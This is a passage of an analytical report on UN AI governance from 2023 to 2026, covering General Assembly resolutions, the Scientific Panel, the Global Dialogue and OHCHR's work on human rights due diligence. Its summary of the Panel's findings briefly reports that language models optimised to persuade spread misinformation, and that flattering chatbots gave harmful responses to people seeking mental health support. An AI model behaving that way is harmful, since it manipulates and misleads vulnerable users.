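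The Assembly then "encourages" states to take seventeen measures, "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities. Practical measures include letting users and outsiders report faults and incidents after a system's launch, and having developers watermark or label AI-generated content where technically feasible. People affected by an automated decision should receive notice and an explanation, and states should promote human oversight, for example through review of the decision or effective redress. If governments acted on this, they would largely address David Kaye's 2018 complaint that people rarely know that an algorithm has been used to assess them.

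In the resolution, the Assembly encouraged companies to act in line with the UN Guiding Principles but did not mention human rights due diligence, which it had called for three months earlier. It took note of OHCHR's work on AI but assigned it no tasks. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, points out that the resolution creates no rules, no process for drafting a treaty and no form of international governance. The Assembly set up UN bodies for AI only in August 2025, in Resolution 79/325.

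### "Refrain from or cease"

Paragraph 5 of the American resolution nevertheless contains the sentence that human rights groups most wanted. In it, the Assembly calls on all member states and, where applicable, others to "refrain from or cease" using two kinds of AI system: those that are "impossible to operate" in line with human rights law, and those that pose "undue risks" to human rights, especially the rights of people in vulnerable situations.

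The idea goes back to OHCHR's 2021 privacy report, and the wording to Resolution 78/213. Changes along the way weakened the sentence in some respects and strengthened it in others.

| | OHCHR's recommendation (2021) | Resolution 78/213 (December 2023) | Resolution 78/265 (March 2024) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems that cannot comply with human rights law | An express ban | Stop using them until adequate safeguards are in place | Stop using them |
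| Other dangerous systems | A moratorium on the sale and use of "high-risk" systems until adequate safeguards are in place | Stop using those that pose "undue risks" until adequate safeguards are in place | Stop using those that pose "undue risks" |
| Examples | Social scoring by governments; sorting people into groups on prohibited grounds | None | None |

The safeguards condition in resolution 78/213 is odd because no safeguard can make a system lawful if it is impossible to operate lawfully. The condition makes sense only for systems that are dangerous but can be operated lawfully, and OHCHR had applied it to those systems. Once the condition was removed, a government could no longer cite it to argue that better safeguards would soon solve the problem.

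The clause is still narrower than what OHCHR recommended. It covers only use, so a company that develops an unlawful system and exports it without operating it can argue that the clause does not apply to it. The clause also does not require states to prohibit anything by law. Because the Assembly gave no examples, a government that uses AI to identify members of a religious minority can deny that its system is impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law. "Undue risks" is as open to argument as OHCHR's "high risk".

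In Derechos Digitales' *Joint statement*, issued soon after the adoption, nine organisations, among them Access Now, ARTICLE 19, Global Partners Digital and Privacy International, strongly commended the clause. They had reason to value it, because it is in a numbered paragraph, opens with "calls upon", and covers companies as well as states. Getting states to accept such a message had been "an uphill battle". The groups also regarded the adoption as unanimous, which overstates what adoption without a vote means, although no country took the opportunity to vote against it. They wanted states to carry the wording into the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation then under negotiation. They saw the clause as a minimum and asked states to go further by banning particular technologies, including software that claims to detect people's emotions or gender.

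In the same statement, the groups recommended Resolution 78/213 as a resource but did not mention that it already contained the clause. The American version was probably the more valuable of the two for other reasons too. The United States, its lead sponsor, is home to many of the largest AI companies, and the resolution had more than 120 co-sponsors. It was also about the benefits of AI for development, so a call to switch some systems off was less expected there than in a human rights resolution. The clause has become a standard for judging later UN texts on AI, including Resolution 63/15.

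### What the joint statement criticised

The nine organisations had five objections to the American resolution. The first was that the Assembly treated the digital divide, the gap in access to technology, as a matter of "stronger partnerships" when closing it urgently required commitments of funding. This is a little unfair, because the Assembly also called for more research funding and for "financing to developing countries", though it named no sum, donor or deadline.

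Their second objection, to the exclusion of military AI, was more serious. Derechos Digitales and the other signatories argued that international law does not allow blanket exemptions for the military or national security, and that armies need safety standards at least as much as civilians do. They also saw no agreed way to separate military from civilian uses when the same system serves both. They cited the European Union's AI Act, which they said gives police, border and security authorities dangerous loopholes. The American resolution does not exempt police or border guards as such, but the Assembly did not define "non-military", and a government could try to interpret the exclusion broadly. Resolution 78/213 has no military exclusion, so anyone who wants to apply the "refrain from or cease" clause to an army can cite that text, though only with its condition about safeguards.

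The groups also found the provisions on participation weak. They wanted civil society, Indigenous communities and marginalised people to have a real say in decisions about AI that affect them, and objected to the hedged language in the paragraph introducing the 17 measures. They accused the Assembly of expecting technology to solve problems such as climate change, when the obstacle was a lack of political will and cooperation between states.

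Their last objection was that the Assembly did not treat human rights as part of development. The resolution repeatedly refers to the Sustainable Development Goals, UN members' 17 goals for 2030, but mostly discusses human rights in separate passages. A reader could conclude that a country should first use AI to pursue the goals and check for human rights violations afterwards.

The statement also criticised how states had negotiated the text. The United States had taken it straight to the full Assembly, bypassing the usual and more collaborative committee route. The groups asked states not to repeat this, and to work on an AI resolution within the UN's human rights system to complement the one on development. Three months later, China also took a text straight to the full Assembly. The Council did not take up the suggestion of a human rights resolution on AI until Resolution 63/15.

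### The Chinese resolution of July 2024

While some critics thought the American text had too little on human rights, the South Centre (2024), a Geneva policy institute set up by developing countries, thought it did not adequately cover what mattered most to those countries. It named the digital divide, capacity-building, ethics, bias and unfair exploitation of data. Capacity-building means helping a country acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions it needs to use and govern AI.

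China made capacity-building the subject of its own resolution, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024. It had over 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, described the American text as "more general" and thanked the United States for its positive role. Like the American text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) covers only non-military AI. Both texts begin their numbered paragraphs with the same promise, to bridge digital divides "between and within countries", but differ after that.

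| | American text (78/265) | Chinese text (78/311) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | AI should speed up progress on all 17 goals, with help for developing countries and safeguards for everyone | Narrowing the gap between countries is the main purpose; states should enjoy "equal opportunities" in AI |
| Access to technology | Technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", funding, and help with using data and computing power | Technology transfer on the same terms, training, joint laboratories, and a "non-discriminatory business environment" |
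| Human rights | "Refrain from or cease" clause; privacy, discrimination, explanation and redress | General respect for human rights; measures against racism and algorithmic bias; nothing on privacy |
| Companies | Encouraged to follow the UN Guiding Principles | No mention of the UN Guiding Principles |
| Follow-up | No new report | Report by the Secretary-General on developing countries' challenges |

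China's drafters evidently worked from the American text. They kept its definition of trustworthy AI up to "human rights and international law" but cut the next words, "privacy preserving". The American preamble also has a long sentence on what badly designed or misused AI can do, including discrimination and arbitrary interference with privacy. The Chinese version opens this sentence the same way but ends it with "potential risks and challenges".

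The Assembly kept its earlier position when it adopted China's resolution. The preamble to 78/311 reaffirms both 78/213 and 78/265, and with them the call to stop using unlawful systems. Two numbered paragraphs also require respect for human rights, one of them in national plans for AI. But apart from freedom from discrimination, the resolution names no specific right that an AI system might violate, and it identifies no use of AI that a government should give up. This makes it more convenient to quote than the earlier resolutions for a state that prefers to discuss human rights in general terms.

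The United States and China were closer on access to technology than their rivalry suggests. Both resolutions use the phrase "on mutually agreed terms", which means that the owner of a technology has to consent to its transfer, so neither obliges American or Chinese companies to share their models or source code. The American text is more specific in that it mentions computing power, which many developing countries lack and the Chinese text does not name.

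The American and Chinese texts differ most sharply on trade. Both contain the words "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". In the American text they are part of a long sentence about cooperation between governments, companies and researchers. In the Chinese text they have their own paragraph, in which the Assembly "calls upon the international community" to provide such an environment. That paragraph is probably aimed at American restrictions on technology and investment. When the Assembly adopted the Chinese text, Fu strongly criticised a rule that the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, ABC News reported. Chinese diplomats can now quote the paragraph against such rules, though American diplomats can answer that it is a general appeal and mentions no restriction.

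The Chinese resolution gave a fuller list of the kinds of help developing countries should get, and it requested a report that keeps the subject on the Assembly's agenda. It encouraged more financing but committed no one to provide it, and it asked the Secretary-General to write the report "within existing resources". It did not address the unfair exploitation of data, which had worried the South Centre.

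### Military AI

In December 2024, the Assembly addressed military AI, which it had previously excluded. The Netherlands and South Korea proposed the resolution, which grew out of international conferences in 2023 and 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted UN resolution on the implications of artificial intelligence in military domain*. The draft's 22 sponsors included the United States but not China or Russia. The disarmament committee approved it in November, and the Assembly adopted it on 24 December as Resolution 79/239, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions. It is the only one of the Assembly's four texts on which states voted.

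The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) is mainly about peace and security, including the risks of an arms race or a war started by miscalculation. In the first numbered paragraph, which matters most for human rights, the Assembly affirms that international law, including the UN Charter, the law of armed conflict and human rights law, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. An army therefore cannot argue that human rights law is irrelevant to its AI systems merely because they are military.

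However, the Assembly qualified this affirmation by saying that the law applies "to matters governed by it", and states disagree about how much wartime conduct human rights law governs. A government that thinks the law of armed conflict largely displaces human rights law on the battlefield could vote for this wording without changing its view. The Assembly did not list any rights or ask armies to stop using systems that cannot comply with the law. In the preamble, it mentioned the need for safeguards, including human judgement and control over the use of force. Otherwise, it encouraged states to keep talking and asked the Secretary-General to collect their views in a report, with a focus on matters other than lethal autonomous weapons.

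Resolution 79/239 excludes civilian AI just as 78/265 excludes military AI, and neither contains a test for telling them apart. The UN disarmament office's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* lists counter-terrorism and border security among military and security applications, but in many countries these are police work. Suppose a government installs cameras along a border, with software that picks out people crossing at night and guesses their nationality from their faces. The Assembly's unconditional call to stop using unlawful AI applies if the police run the system, but the government can claim that it no longer applies once the army takes over the same cameras.

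## 2024 to July 2026: the Global Digital Compact, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

None of the Assembly's AI resolutions of 2023 and 2024 created a body to follow up on them. The plan for one came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened in October 2023 to recommend how the world should govern the technology. The group's 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

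### The Advisory Body and the Global Digital Compact

The Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024, with seven recommendations. The first two were for a scientific panel to assess AI and a policy dialogue that would bring governments and others together twice a year. The others were for an exchange for technical standards, a network for building skills, a global fund for AI, a framework for governing training data, and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. The members also discussed an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one yet. They wanted human rights law to be one of the foundations of AI governance, though none of the seven recommendations was mainly about human rights.

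Three days later, at a summit in New York, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. In it, states committed to creating the scientific panel and the dialogue. Minkara, on the site of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel the "direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation. Work on the global fund has gone more slowly, and in July 2026 Guterres was still preparing his proposals for it.

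Most of the Compact's human rights commitments concern digital technology in general. States promised to uphold human rights law throughout the life cycle of new technologies, to make their digital legislation comply with it, and to set up safeguards, including human rights due diligence, oversight and remedies. They called on companies to apply the UN Guiding Principles. They also recognised an OHCHR service that advises governments and companies on request, but offered it no new money from the UN budget.

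The part on AI is less substantial. States wanted to understand the technology's effects better, make national rules more compatible, help developing countries build capacity, and promote transparency, accountability and human oversight. They left out the call to "refrain from or cease" using unlawful AI systems, which the nine organisations behind the 2024 joint statement had asked them to include.

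### How the Scientific Panel works

States took another eleven months to agree on how the two bodies would operate. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

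Under it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates, chooses 40 names and sends the list to the Assembly, which appoints them. He has to look for outstanding expertise in "artificial intelligence and related fields" and balance the list by region and gender. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so.

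The Panel's main task is to write an annual report that brings together existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It can also write shorter briefs on particular themes. The reports have to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can, for example, describe what happens when police use facial recognition but is not supposed to tell governments to stop using it. The Panel's two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, present the report at the Global Dialogue and can brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

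The Assembly gave the Panel no power to demand information from companies, which is a serious handicap. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) observed in its first report that even government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

### How the Global Dialogue works

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It takes place once a year, rather than twice, as the Advisory Body had wanted, and lasts at most two days. The first was to be in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit of the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The second is in New York in May 2027. Each has a high-level session for governments, a presentation by the Panel and discussions by theme.

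The first Dialogue could produce only a summary by its two co-chairs, who are ambassadors appointed by the President of the UN General Assembly. States do not negotiate the summary, so it does not represent their agreement. But the Assembly instructed the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, scheduled for 2027, to consult governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

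At that review the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, although they are more permanent than the Advisory Body was. Their funding is also uncertain. The Assembly asked the secretariat to support both "within existing resources" and invited states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. In its first report, the Panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation.

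### The limit to non-military AI

Negotiators tightened the exclusion of military AI over successive drafts of Resolution 79/325. The second draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned this limit only by citing the Compact's commitments "in the non-military domain". The third draft, of 24 June 2025, stated that the resolution itself "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. The fourth draft, of 17 July, extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the final text kept this wording.

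The last change mattered most because the final wording prevents the experts appointed under the resolution from studying military uses of AI, which simply omitting the subject would not have done. The Scientific Panel cited this wording as the reason its first report leaves out military AI and autonomous weapons. It treated the misuse of chemical and biological technology the same way where it concerns the military.

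The text, like the Assembly's earlier AI resolutions, contains no test for separating military from civilian uses. The Panel discussed government surveillance, so it evidently does not regard all security matters as military.

### Human rights in Resolution 79/325

Human rights appear once in the UN General Assembly's resolution, in paragraph 4. That paragraph defines the purpose of the Dialogue as helping AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and closing digital divides, then lists seven subjects for discussion. The fifth is how to respect, protect and promote human rights in relation to AI. The sixth, on transparency, accountability and human oversight, is closely related. The criteria for members of the Panel do not include expertise in human rights.

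| | Global Digital Compact (September 2024) | Resolution 79/325 (August 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human rights law | States will uphold it throughout the life cycle of new technologies | One of seven subjects for the Dialogue |
| Companies | Should apply the UN Guiding Principles and conduct due diligence | May take part in the Dialogue and donate money |
| OHCHR | Recognised for its advisory service | Not named |
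| Call to stop using unlawful AI systems | Absent | Absent, but the preamble recalls two resolutions that contain it |

The comparison is slightly unfair because the Compact states policy, while Resolution 79/325 sets working rules. The resolution's preamble also recalls the Compact, so the Assembly did not withdraw any commitment. But working rules determine who gets invited, who writes the papers and what goes on the agenda. A delegation that wants the Dialogue to spend its two days on computing power and training can cite the stated purpose, while one that wants to discuss unlawful surveillance can cite only one item on a list.

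### The vote on the Panel's members

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 places, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* reported that ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them. OHCHR was not among the reviewers. Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026.

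The United States had let Resolution 79/325 pass without a vote six months earlier, but this time it asked for one. The Assembly appointed the whole list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

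The United States objected to the bodies themselves. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and warned the UN against trying to "regulate or stifle" a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. The warning about regulation is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which gives neither body the power to make rules. Supporters of the Council could use another part of the speech, which called for the UN to return to its "core missions" and named human rights as one of them.

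Ukraine complained only about the Russian nominee. It said that the nominee's close links to Russian institutions and role in running a large state-owned bank raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Members have to disclose such links, but the resolution does not bar people who have them, and states had to accept or reject the list as a whole.

Other governments were already trying to influence the Panel's work. China asked it to make capacity-building a "core issue". The United Kingdom wanted the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

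The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs. Most of the 40 members work on AI or its applications. Sonia Livingstone, a British specialist in children's rights online, is one of the exceptions.

### What the Panel found on human rights

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July. The Panel's members said they broadly agreed with the findings, but did not each endorse every point. Three of the report's sections deal largely with human rights, including children's rights.

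Some of the Scientific Panel's findings resemble what Kaye wrote in 2018 and OHCHR in 2021. The Panel found that AI lets governments and companies monitor whole populations, and that the demand for data at every stage of the AI life cycle is a "formidable challenge to the right to privacy". Biased systems can discriminate, most often against people who are already disadvantaged. Many systems that make decisions about people are still too opaque for those people to hold anyone legally responsible or obtain a remedy. These points are now harder to dismiss as the opinion of human rights lawyers, because 40 scientists from every region accept them.

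The Panel had much more to add on freedom of opinion. Kaye had left open whether AI could interfere with this right by shaping how people form their views. By 2026 experiments had found that further training could make a language model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and that the right instructions could add another 27 per cent. Between 15 and 40 per cent of the claims made by models optimised in this way were probably misinformation, but the false claims persuaded people as well as the true ones. In one laboratory study, a model built to persuade moved opposing voters up to 25 percentage points towards its position.

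The Panel concluded that AI's use in elections affects the rights to privacy, freedom of thought, freedom of opinion and participation in public affairs, and cited the articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights that protect them. It did not say when persuasion becomes a violation. Advertisements also try to change minds, and that alone does not make them unlawful. Kaye's question therefore remains open in law, though it is no longer speculative.

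Some of the report's language is also stronger than its evidence. The Panel wrote in one section that AI-assisted disinformation "is undermining a trustworthy information ecosystem", but acknowledged in its list of gaps that the path from individual conversations with AI to effects on society "remains poorly understood". The second statement fits the evidence better, since most of the numbers come from controlled experiments.

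A widely repeated statistic has a similar problem. In one place the Panel wrote that 99 per cent of deepfake videos (realistic AI-made fakes) target women and girls. Elsewhere it made a similar claim only about deepfake pornography. The narrower claim is more plausible, because the Panel also described dozens of deepfakes of public figures made around elections.

The Panel cited an estimate that people had made sexualised deepfakes from pictures of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of abuse in 2025. The Panel was also worried about chatbots that flatter and agree with their users. Many people use them for mental health support, and studies found harmful responses in 9 per cent of interactions. Families have sued, alleging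 that chatbots contributed to suicides.

The Panel may not prescribe policy, but it called a move "from content moderation to system architecture" the most urgent shift in governance. Regulators would pay less attention to individual posts and more to how companies design systems that target people, amplify content and hold attention. This could reduce the excessive deletion of posts that had worried Kaye, but it would require regulators to understand systems that companies keep secret.

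The Panel described human rights due diligence and impact assessments as "established tools" for finding and reducing risks. It cited a study of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities, which researchers had used to develop a method for such assessments. This is evidence that assessments are feasible, but not that they reduce harm. The Panel found that evidence on the real effects of AI governance measures in general "remains thin", which is an important gap because due diligence has been the UN's main answer to harmful AI since 2021. The Panel plans a brief on how well governance measures work.

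Some human rights groups wanted much more. The Manushya Foundation (2026) called the report worse than a disappointment. In its view, the Panel had gathered "damning evidence" of how much wealth and power a few AI companies hold, then fell back on technical and "market-friendly remedies". The states that wrote the mandate are partly responsible, because a panel that may not prescribe policy can hardly recommend breaking up companies. But the Panel could have been more specific about the law without telling governments what to do. For example, it could have examined whether any safeguard makes live facial recognition in public places compatible with the right to privacy.

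### The first Global Dialogue

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva for the Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, had grouped the seven subjects from Resolution 79/325 into four themes. One combined human rights with transparency, accountability and human oversight. The others were the opportunities and effects of AI, the divides between countries, and safe AI with compatible rules.

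In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres named human rights as one of four priorities, under the heading of "red lines". In justice, health care and policing, he said, "machines can inform, but humans must decide". He proposed that companies whose systems children can reach pledge to test them for risks to children under independent oversight, prevent them from generating sexual images of children, and connect children in distress with a person who can help. Although the Dialogue's remit is civilian, he also repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons, because "AI does not respect that line".

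Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, opened the session on human rights. He said that medicines go through years of trials before anyone can sell them, and asked whether the world was taking the same care with AI. His most useful contribution was to define human oversight. The Council and the Assembly have called for oversight since 2021 without explaining it, and the Panel had just reported that nobody has turned it into a measurable requirement. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, Türk said that an identified person must have the authority, competence, time and independence to do the job, and the power to change or stop the system.

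An inspector can check whether human oversight meets Türk's test. Suppose a welfare office has one employee approve 400 automated refusals a day. She is a human in the loop, but she has only about a minute for each case, so the oversight fails the test for time. If she cannot overrule the software, it also fails the test for power.

Sima Bahous, the head of UN Women, argued in the same session that the principles already exist but states and companies fail to apply them. In her agency's survey, almost one in four women activists, human rights defenders and journalists had experienced online violence involving AI. Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, a Moroccan minister, was less sure that existing law is enough. She said that a child cannot perceive an algorithm's psychological manipulation and an inspector cannot easily measure it, and she supported "cognitive rights", which she traced to Chile.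 Her approach would require new law as well as enforcement.

Human rights received much less attention elsewhere in the programme. Five civil society coalitions found the discussion of human rights "uneven across thematic areas" in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published on 31 July. They also thought that women and Indigenous peoples had too few representatives at the meeting, and that governments and other participants had little chance to talk to each other directly.

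The coalitions wanted the co-chairs' summary to state that human rights law already applies to AI, and to call for bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and harmful social scoring. The coalitions based their case for bans on the General Assembly's American-led resolution of March 2024, but they somewhat overstated it, because it does not require states to prohibit anything by law.

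The co-chairs later published their summary. They observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists. The first is that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks. The second is that large divides persist in computing power, data and skills. The third is that human rights, and in particular the protection of children, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle". The fourth is that no government or company can govern AI alone, so the UN is a useful place to meet.

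None of the four contains a ban, a moratorium or a reference to due diligence. "Considered" is also weaker than the Compact's promise to uphold human rights law, although the co-chairs were describing a conversation and had no authority to set a standard. The emphasis on children probably reflects where agreement is easiest. Few governments will defend chatbots that harm children, but many use facial recognition and would resist a paragraph against it.

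### The part of OHCHR and the Council

OHCHR had a supporting role in both bodies. Two of its staff were among the nine rapporteurs from UN agencies listed in the Scientific Panel's secretariat, which the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinated. UNESCO supplied three and ITU two. At the Dialogue, OHCHR and the World Bank jointly prepared the human rights session, and a World Bank official credited OHCHR with most of the work. ITU and UNESCO coordinated the secretariat for the whole meeting. OHCHR therefore had considerable influence over who spoke in the human rights session, but less over how much the other three sessions dealt with human rights.

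Resolution 79/325 gives the Council no part in the Panel or the Dialogue. The Panel reports to the Assembly and the Dialogue, and the resolution does not require anyone to send its findings to the Council or to consult the special procedures. The Council can cite the Panel's work in its resolutions, but only the Assembly can change the Panel's mandate. In the Global Network Initiative's report, the five coalitions saw a risk that the older human rights bodies would lose out. They asked the Dialogue's organisers to stress that OHCHR, the special procedures and the Council need enough money to keep monitoring and responding to harm from AI.

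## 2024 to August 2026: the human rights bodies turn to the duties of states and companies

While the Assembly was planning and setting up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, the human rights bodies in Geneva were doing their own work on AI. Most of it concerned what existing human rights law requires of governments and companies that make, buy or use AI.

### A list of options for the Council

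In January 2024 the Council's President, Omar Zniber of Morocco, appointed the ambassadors of the Gambia, Luxembourg and South Korea to look into the Council's role on AI and the digital divide. They responded in April with their *Human Rights* (2024), an informal diplomatic document that commits no government, known as a "non-paper".

The ambassadors began with the benefits of AI, such as software that helps human rights defenders gather and analyse evidence faster. The risks they listed included some that were less familiar in Geneva, such as a state prosecuting people with AI tools that the defence cannot match. They also noted that some people see AI that escapes human control as a threat to the right to life.

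Most of the ambassadors' eleven options would have continued existing work, such as passing resolutions, hosting debates and asking OHCHR for reports. The more ambitious ones included appointing new independent experts on data and AI, and making recommendations to the Assembly on how human rights law should develop. The ambassadors also suggested bringing AI into the periodic review of each state's human rights record. In that review, other states could ask a particular government about the systems it runs, which a general resolution does not allow.

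Zniber said at a meeting in early September 2024 that he had sent the results to the President of the General Assembly and to the diplomats negotiating the Global Digital Compact, according to the unofficial transcript in Digital Watch's *UN Human Rights Council*. At the same meeting, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of ITU, said that none of the top 100 computing centres able to train large AI models was in a developing country.

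OHCHR had meanwhile finished the mapping report that the Council requested in Resolution 53/29. Scott Campbell, a senior human rights officer, presented it at the start of July, according to the Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR's Mapping Report on Human Rights and New and Emerging* (2024). The report covers the work of the Council, OHCHR, the special procedures and the treaty bodies (the expert committees that monitor the human rights treaties).

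Zniber concluded from the mapping that established principles, including non-discrimination, necessity and proportionality, remain relevant to digital technology. South Korea's ambassador, Yun Seong Deok, later said the UN's use of these principles suffered from poor coordination, overlaps, contradictions and too little implementation, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 31st meeting* (2025).

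### Resolution 59/11

Yun was introducing Resolution 59/11, the fourth in the new-technologies series. The UN Human Rights Council adopted it without a vote on 7 July 2025. Forty states had sponsored the draft when the core group submitted it, and 21 more joined before the Council adopted it.

The most important change on AI since 2023 was a call for states and others to refrain from using systems that cannot operate lawfully. In Resolution 53/29 the Council had addressed such systems only in a preamble paragraph on "unacceptable risk". The new text took its language from the Assembly's Resolution 78/213, which Czechia had drafted in New York, and Czechia's representative welcomed the addition. States in Geneva had resisted such a request for years and accepted it once the Assembly had adopted the wording.

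The Council gave OHCHR three tasks:

- to hold regular meetings of the UN human rights bodies and other UN agencies that work on digital technology;
- to write a study clarifying what states must do, and what companies are responsible for, throughout the life cycle of these technologies;
- to bring states, companies, academics and civil society together to share good practice.

None of these is the kind of new expert post the three ambassadors had suggested. The estimated cost was $107,200, about twice that of the first resolution in the series. Germany praised the core group for keeping the cost as low as possible.

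Most speakers supported the text, but for different reasons. Brazil was worried about unregulated technology in elections and wanted states to discuss regulation within the UN. Chile valued the references to the UN Guiding Principles and to technology-facilitated violence against women.

China had abstained in 2021 and disassociated itself in 2023, but this time it joined the consensus. It still complained that the paragraph on the meeting with civil society did not clearly follow the Council's rules on which organisations may take part, and that the text contained language that not all states had agreed on. It did not say which language. India, which had also disassociated itself in 2023, was no longer a Council member, and neither was the United States, so the smoother adoption is only partly evidence that opinions had changed.

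### The Working Group's report on buying and using AI

Earlier in the same session, the Council heard two reports on AI and business. OHCHR's report covered how the UN Guiding Principles apply to technology companies, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)*. The other report, by the Working Group on business and human rights, one of the Council's special procedures, covered governments and companies that use AI but do not develop it. The group's chair, Lyra Jakulevičienė, presented it on 19 June, according to the Geneva Centre's *Interactive Dialogue with the Working Group on the Issue of Human Rights* (2025).

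*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, draws on more than 75 written submissions, as well as interviews and consultations. The Working Group found that many states and companies know little about which AI systems they use or what harm those systems could do.

They saw public procurement, or government purchasing, as a chance to prevent that harm. A ministry can demand tests and information before it signs a contract, but afterwards it may depend on the supplier for updates and be unable to switch. Only a few large companies develop AI, so buyers have limited choice, and officials rarely have the time or technical knowledge to question a supplier's claims. To help with this, Chile had written standard tender documents that ask suppliers for an analysis of bias, extra data protection measures and statistics on how fairly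 a model treats different groups.

The Working Group also criticized the new binding laws. The European Union's AI Act bans some systems inside the Union but allows companies to export them, and it exempts police and migration authorities from listing their high-risk systems in a public database. The Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding treaty on the subject, lets each state decide how far the rules apply to private companies and has exemptions for national security.

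The experts went further on prohibitions than OHCHR had in 2021. They wanted states to agree urgently on "red lines" against certain uses, and named remote real-time facial recognition, mass surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring. OHCHR had asked only for a conditional suspension of remote biometric recognition, and had not called for a ban on crime-prediction software. This is an example of the inconsistency Yun complained of. A government that wants to keep using facial recognition can point out that UN experts disagree about whether it could ever be lawful.

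The Working Group listed the red lines in its conclusions. In its recommendations to states, it asked only for a ban on systems that "cannot comply with international human rights standards" and did not repeat the examples. Its other main recommendations were more specific.

| Addressee | Recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| States | Carry out human rights due diligence on AI and require it of others |
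| States | Tell people before using AI systems that affect their rights |
| States | Make public authorities and companies register the AI systems they use |
| States | Shift the burden of proof to the company or authority when someone alleges harm |
| Companies | Find out which AI systems they use, and do due diligence on them |
| Companies | Put human rights requirements into their own tenders |
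| Companies | Give a body at board level responsibility for AI and human rights |
| Companies | Set up a way for people to complain and get a remedy directly |

Shifting the burden of proof would probably make the most difference. If a ranking program rejects a man's job application, he may have to show under ordinary rules that the program discriminated, though the employer and the supplier have all the data. The Working Group's proposal would instead require the employer to show that the program did not discriminate.

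Other recommendations need more work. The recommendation on registration has no threshold, so on its face it covers a corner shop's spam filter as well as a bank's credit scoring. The Working Group also wanted companies to request people's consent before deploying AI, but OHCHR had doubted in 2021 that employees can freely refuse. The report is mostly about narrow AI, built for particular tasks, so it is less useful to an office that buys a general-purpose chatbot.

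The central point for companies holds despite these problems. In a statement carried by ReliefWeb, the experts said, "Businesses cannot outsource their human rights responsibilities." A bank that buys a biased credit model, for example, is still responsible for how it treats its customers.

### Due diligence as a duty of states

On 18 June 2026, OHCHR published the study that the Council had requested in Resolution 59/11, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. In the study (A/HRC/62/33), OHCHR argued that existing law requires states to carry out human rights due diligence, which UN bodies had previously discussed mainly as something companies do.

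OHCHR's claim goes further than the Council's privacy resolutions of 2021 and 2023, which only "encouraged" states to conduct due diligence on AI. If OHCHR is right, a government that uses AI on its population without checking for harm may be breaking international law.

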